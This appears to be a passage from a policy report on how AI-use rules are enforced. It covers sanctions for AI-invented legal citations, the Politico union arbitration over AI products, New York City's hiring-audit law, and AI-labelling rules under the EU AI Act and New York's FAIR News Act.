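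Nobody knows how many court filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the count can't be turned into a rate. If American lawyers made 100,000 such filings in the period that produced the 361 cases, courts found invented material in about one in 280, but if they made ten million, it was about one in 28,000. The proportion of careless filings could have fallen by half since 2024 while the count went up, because far more lawyers now use AI. The count may also have risen because judges and opponents have learned to look for fake cases, and because Charlotin's list, which was only a few months old in July 2025, may be missing more of the early cases than of the recent ones. The count doesn't show how many fake citations there would have been without the sanctions, only that the sanctions haven't eliminated them.

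#### Why fines may not reach the people who make the mistake

Lawyers who cite invented cases usually believe the cases are real, whereas ICML reviewers who pasted papers into a chatbot knew they were doing it. The threat of a fine can only make lawyers check their citations more, and only if they suspect that some might be false.

Tools sold specifically to lawyers make this harder. They come from companies that lawyers have trusted for decades, but the tools invent or misstate material in 17% to 33% of answers, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In April 2026 a federal appeals court, in a case involving a lawyer who had used one of them, warned that the risk remains even when a trusted provider sponsors the tool. Better models alone may not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of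 ChatGPT. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% in the earliest to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version, then rose again to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. They didn't test any 2026 models.

A Delaware case from November 2026 gives reason to doubt that policies reliably prevent errors. A lawyer learned that his brief contained quotations that did not exist. In his correction, he removed the quotation marks but did not fix what the brief wrongly said about the cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had written rules on AI and had trained over 200 staff. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself and did not penalize the firm. Firms may well notice that a policy can help them in court even when it hasn't prevented the error.

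Judges have fairly consistently treated honesty as a reason for leniency. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. This leniency encourages people to admit a mistake, but only once someone has found it.

### The chance of being caught, the penalty and the promise

| | Journals' disclosure rules | ICML's ban for reviewers | US courts and invented citations |
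|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks for breaches | Hardly anyone | The organizers, in every review under the ban | Opponents, law clerks and judges |
| Chance of discovery | Very low | Perhaps one offender in six, possibly far lower | High for a nonexistent case if someone looks it up, lower for a misdescribed one |
| Penalty | Rejection or retraction, if anyone notices | Rejection of the reviewer's own papers | Often no fine; median $3,000 where the record shows an amount |
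| Did the person accept the rule? | It is in the author guidelines, which some haven't read | Yes, before reviewing | The lawyer signs each filing |
| Result | 76 of 75,172 papers disclosed AI use | 22.5% of those surveyed admitted a breach; the ban still reduced AI use | Cases rising, rate unknown |

These cases differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most, but they suggest that a severe penalty has little effect unless there is some chance of being caught. A journal can retract a paper, which damages a scientist's reputation more than a $3,000 fine would, yet authors ignore its disclosure rule because editors can't tell when they have broken it.

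Newsroom AI policies probably don't need harsher penalties, because employers can already dismiss reporters, which is a heavier penalty than most judges have imposed on lawyers. Newsrooms lack an equivalent of opposing counsel, who are trained to check citations and paid to find fault with them. Readers have neither the knowledge nor the incentive to check an article this way unless it is about them.

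Courts also have an easier rule to enforce. They mostly punish lawyers for false citations and leave them free to use AI, so a judge only has to check whether the cited case exists. Newsrooms could adopt a similar rule for quotations and sources, as Ars Technica partly did after its own scandal. That wouldn't help when an accurate story lacks an AI label, and even in law the rule works best on crude errors. Liu and colleagues planted mistakes in excerpts from legal briefs and had AI systems look for them. The best system, built on GPT-5, found 84.4% of the mistakes but only about half of the wrong page references, and it also flagged many correct citations. Liu and colleagues point out that when lawyers don't check their citations, opponents and courts have to spend time and money doing it.

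An explicit promise seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee compliance. More than a fifth of the ICML reviewers surveyed broke a ban they had agreed to only weeks or months before. Courts are now trying something similar. One US state changed its rules in 2026 so that filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist, and Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing should vouch for its citations and quotations. A federal appeals court covering Texas considered its own certification rule and declined to adopt one. Lawyers already vouch for their filings by signing them, so a separate certification serves only as a reminder.

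A reminder may still help people who don't know that chatbots invent cases, probably including many who represent themselves in court. It will do less for a lawyer who knows the risk but is facing a deadline. Lawyers who got caught have told judges that they were short of time, and ICML's reviewers said much the same. The penalties in both professions did not reduce that time pressure.

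## Do union contracts and laws control AI use better than codes?

A union contract made the American news company Politico give up two AI products. No newsroom AI policy is known to have made an owner give up AI products it wanted. Laws have achieved less so far. New York City has required employers to audit their automated hiring tools since 2023, but few seem to have published an audit. The European Union began requiring labels on some AI-generated news in August 2026, but it exempts text that an editor has reviewed.

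### How Politico lost two AI products

Politico belongs to Axel Springer, the publisher of *Bild*. The PEN Guild, part of the NewsGuild, represents Politico's American journalists, who ratified their first contract in 2024. The contract requires the company to give the union 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing an AI tool that would materially change the journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's own ethical standards and have human oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025).

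Politico ran AI-written "Live Summaries" near the top of its homepage during the August 2024 Democratic National Convention and again for the vice-presidential debate, without human editing. It also gave paying subscribers Report-Builder, a tool that wrote 500-word policy reports citing Politico journalists' articles. Nobody in the newsroom reviewed the reports. The union began filing grievances in August 2024.

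In the arbitration hearing, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz was asked whether he would publish some of Report-Builder's faulty output as articles. He said no, because the information "does not reflect reality" (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). But he argued that the tool sat "outside the newsroom", since product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not check its output. On this reasoning, the editorial standards did not apply because the output had no editorial review, which was what the union was complaining about.

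The arbitrator evidently disagreed. On November 26, 2025 he found that Politico had broken the contract with both products. It had not given the union notice or a chance to bargain, it had left errors in the summaries uncorrected, and the reports contained mistakes that newsroom standards would not have allowed. He accepted that AI was faster, but wrote that where accuracy and accountability matter, AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". A company with a better model might now escape that criticism, but it would still have to give the union notice.

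These findings come from the union's summary of the ruling. Management did not dispute them in its message to staff, in which the chief executive and the global editor-in-chief wrote that they respected the decision and would keep to the contract. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) prints the message in full.

After months of negotiating a remedy with the union, Politico agreed in May 2026 to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) describes the offense as introducing the tools without the union's permission, but the contract terms the union describes give it no veto. If Politico had given notice, bargained and put an editor in charge of the output, it could probably have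 launched both products.

### What a policy would not have supplied

If Politico had put the same sentence about human oversight in an AI policy and had no union, a journalist who objected to the summaries would have had to complain to the managers who had approved them. The managers could have answered that the product was outside the newsroom, and nobody could have overruled them. Under the contract, the union had the right to bring the complaint, an outsider decided what the words meant, and the company had to accept his decision. Management also can't change a contract on its own, as it can a policy.

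This case is better evidence of constraint than almost anything in the record of press councils. Management built the products, defended them at a hearing and gave them up after losing. Report-Builder may have been selling badly, which would have made it easier to drop, but Politico is very unlikely to have agreed never to bring either product back if it had won.

However, the contract did not stop Politico from breaching its terms in the same year that the journalists ratified them. The remedy came 21 months after the first grievances, and Report-Builder seems to have stayed available for much of that time. The union's announcements mention no fine or compensation. A company that expects a dispute to take two years and, at worst, to end with the loss of the product might reasonably launch first.

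Detection was also unusually easy because the summaries were on the homepage, where the journalists could read them. A contract does much less about a reporter who has a chatbot draft her town council story, because management has not introduced a new tool. If her editor disciplined her, the union would probably defend her. Readers have no rights under the contract. They benefited at Politico because the journalists did not want their names and reporting attached to errors, but readers' and journalists' interests will not always coincide.

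### How many journalists have such a contract?

In July 2026 the NewsGuild's president told Axios that the union had between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI terms. An earlier, undated count by its parent union, CWA, was 58. The newer figure leaves out other unions, such as the Writers Guild of America East, which represents journalists at ABC News, and it can't show what share of American newsrooms have such terms. Only about one in six journalists had a union in 2022, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

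The terms also vary a great deal:

- ABC News may not lay off current employees because of generative AI, and must give notice before bringing AI systems into the newsroom.
- Ziff Davis, a publisher of technology sites, may use AI for any editorial task, but human editors must direct and review the result, Nieman Lab reported in 2024.
- Technology staff at *The New York Times* won a committee to discuss the effects of generative AI, after an eight-day strike. NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* also quotes a contract that makes the company label certain material "AI-Generated Content".

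A union has far less to take to an arbitrator when its contract sets up a committee to discuss AI than when it requires 60 days' notice. Counting contracts with AI terms therefore has the same weakness as counting newsroom AI policies, because a count doesn't show how much each one binds the employer.

The best evidence that contract wording matters comes from the newspaper chain McClatchy, which has introduced a tool that summarizes reporters' stories, rewrites them for particular audiences and produces video scripts. According to Columbia Journalism Review, whether and how a McClatchy paper tells readers about the tool depends on whether its newsroom has a union and what the contract says. Because the papers share an owner and a tool, much of the difference in disclosure probably comes from the contracts. Unions at four of the papers have also filed grievances, arguing that McClatchy failed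 to give the notice their contracts require for major changes in technology.

In the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, Tony Winton of the News Media Guild, which represents Associated Press journalists, compares negotiating over AI to "nailing Jell-O to the wall" because the technology changes as soon as the two sides have agreed on something. The report also describes newsrooms that have no agreement in place. Journalists at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, struck for 24 hours after more than two years of talks had failed to produce a contract. In the Philippines, where few newsrooms have a union, a director of the national journalists' union said it could only issue statements and recommendations.

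Union contracts are even less available at most other organizations that are writing AI rules. Unions represent 11.2% of American workers, but only 4.4% of those in computer occupations and 1.1% of those in finance, according to Axios.

### A binding law that the city barely enforced

A law can apply whether or not staff have a union. New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 5, 2023 to employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs in the city. An employer must commission an independent bias audit of the tool every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance. Penalties start at $500, according to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026).

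For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The researchers were careful not to call this mass disobedience, because the law covers only software that replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, and each employer decides for itself whether its software qualifies. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law, uses no such software, or has persuaded itself that its software doesn't qualify.

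The law did produce some audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit available by early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Most of these would probably not exist without the law, because employers have little reason to publish statistics on their own bias. But 44 reports is few for a city with so many large employers.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's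 *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department handled complaints inconsistently and did little checking on its own initiative. The department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

Like press councils, the law is weak mainly because it relies on complaints. An applicant who never hears back from a company usually doesn't know that software rejected her, so she doesn't know to complain. The department had powers that no press council has, but it seldom looked for breaches, and when it did, it missed most of what the auditors found.

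### Why European law exempts edited text

The most important labeling duty for news is in Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The law defines deepfakes broadly as AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and would wrongly seem authentic. The article also covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

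The EU caused some confusion about the date by postponing a related duty. Article 50(2) requires companies that make AI systems to put machine-readable marks in the output, and systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to *Leitfaden zu den KI-Kennzeichnungspflichten der EU*, a guide for photographers (Schwelle and Urban, 2026). AI companies must also offer a way to detect their marks. That could eventually help editors and press councils recognize AI text, though a reporter who rewrites a draft may remove the mark.

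The duty to label AI-written text has a large exemption for articles that have been through human review or editorial control and for which a person or company holds editorial responsibility. ProfiFoto, a German photography magazine, describes this as good news for the press. Deepfakes have no equivalent exemption, so a newspaper that generates a realistic picture must label it even if its editor-in-chief approved it. The German Press Council had already made much the same distinction between pictures and text.

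The exemption gives legal weight to the human review that most newsroom AI policies already promised voluntarily. Before August 2026, a European newspaper that skipped its own review usually suffered only if an error came to light. Now it breaks the law if it publishes an unreviewed AI article on a matter of public interest without a label, even if every fact is right. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. A publisher that relies on the exemption must also be able to show that the review took place, which gives it a good reason to keep an AI register, something very few policies mention.

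A publisher could also satisfy the law with a very quick review, because the Act does not specify how thorough a review must be. The town council story would probably qualify for the exemption after a routine edit, even if the editor did not know that a chatbot had drafted it. The law would then require no label in the case where readers are least able to notice AI. The exemption could also have covered Business Insider's article by an invented mother if an editor had read it first, so the Press Council's rule against invented authors would still have been necessary.

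Freelance work complicates this further because the duty falls on whoever uses the AI system under their own authority, which for a commissioned picture is usually the photographer. Publishers are only encouraged to keep the photographer's label, and Schwelle and Urban call this a basic flaw in the Act. They discuss pictures, but the same definition applies to text, so a newspaper might not be responsible when a freelancer secretly uses a chatbot.

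The EU has also published a voluntary code of practice for labeling AI content. Neither that code nor the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But according to Schwelle and Urban, under the guidelines regulators will place more trust in those who sign the code, while others can expect closer questions if an authority checks them. Signing is therefore less voluntary than adopting the SPJ code.

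Nobody yet knows whether European publishers are complying. Schwelle and Urban told photographers not to expect a visit from an official at the end of August, and said it was unclear how strictly national authorities would act against the self-employed. If the authorities wait for complaints about unlabeled text, they may find as little to act on as New York City's department did.

### New York's bill on AI in news

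The New York State legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026, by 53 votes to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly (The Post-Journal, *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature*, 2026). As of October 1, Governor Kathy Hochul had not decided whether to sign it, according to *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) by the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes the bill. She does not appear to have decided since.

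| | EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | New York's FAIR News Act |
|---|---|---|
| Text that needs a label | AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | News content "substantially" created by generative AI |
| Main exemption | Human review or editorial control, plus editorial responsibility | Content eligible for copyright registration |
| Enforcement | National authorities | The state attorney general, with subpoena power |
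| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later offense; possible injunction |
| Status | In force since August 2, 2026 | Awaiting the governor's decision |

New York's exemption depends on how much of the work a human created, while the EU's depends on what an editor did afterward. A chatbot's draft that an editor had checked but hardly changed would need no label in the EU but probably would in New York. The R Street Institute points out that the bill does not define "substantially" and that American copyright law decides case by case whether a work with AI material has enough human authorship. An editor would have to guess before publishing whether an article was exempt. Labeling everything would be safest, but it would make the labels nearly useless to readers.

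Earlier versions of the bill also had sections on telling news workers about AI, overseeing AI systems and protecting jobs, but the final version has only transparency requirements and enforcement, according to the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025). Journalists in New York who want a say over AI tools will still have to get it through a contract.

Hochul gave one hint of her thinking on November 20, when she vetoed a different bill that would have made AI companies warn users that answers may be inaccurate. She objected that it also covered artistic and expressive content and might breach free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The FAIR News Act covers only news, so that objection fits it less well, but American courts protect the press from regulation more strongly than almost any other business.

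### Does a label control what a newspaper publishes?

New York's publishers and broadcasters told lawmakers that the bill conflicts with decades of precedent against state regulation of the press, according to the R Street Institute. The leading case is *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. Publishers fear that if the state can ask how an article was written, it can pressure newspapers whose articles it dislikes.

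Supporters can reply that a label does not control content, because a newspaper could publish the same facts and opinions and would only have to add a true statement about how it made the article. NewsGuild of New York (2026), which campaigned for the bill, presents it as a way to make media companies transparent. The industry is not united against the bill, since the broadcasters 1010 WINS and WPIX signed memos of support, according to the New York State Assembly.

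This reply is a fairly strong defense of labels in general, but it doesn't settle the legal question. The Florida law also left newspapers free to print whatever they liked, and the Supreme Court still held that it intruded on the work of editors. American courts more readily let the state require factual disclosures in advertising, but a news story isn't an advertisement. Still, one factual line is a much smaller imposition than a political opponent's reply, so a court could decide either way.

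Other parts of the bill are harder to defend. To prove that AI had "substantially" created an article, the attorney general might demand drafts and chatbot records, which could identify confidential sources. A court could order a newspaper to stop publishing an unlabeled article, although the paper could presumably avoid this by adding the label. The bill also declares that the state "has a strong interest in the preservation of human news work". Opponents can cite that line as evidence that the label is meant to discourage the use of AI as well as inform readers.

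Publishers support some compulsory disclosure. In October 2026 the bosses of eight British national newspapers asked the prime minister to back a law that would make AI bots declare who runs them and why they are collecting content (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*). They can fairly say that a bot copying articles is not exercising editorial judgment. But their argument that people cannot respond to something they cannot identify also applies to readers of unlabeled AI text.

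The powers that would make a labeling law enforceable are the ones publishers fear most. Without access to a newsroom's records, an attorney general could tell no better than a reader whether an accurate, unlabeled article was made with AI. The EU's exemption has the same problem, because an authority that doubts a publisher's claim of human review has to ask how its editors worked. Governments could leave that question to a press council, which is not part of the state, but the *Telegraph*'s refusal to explain itself to IPSO suggests that publishers would not open their records willingly.
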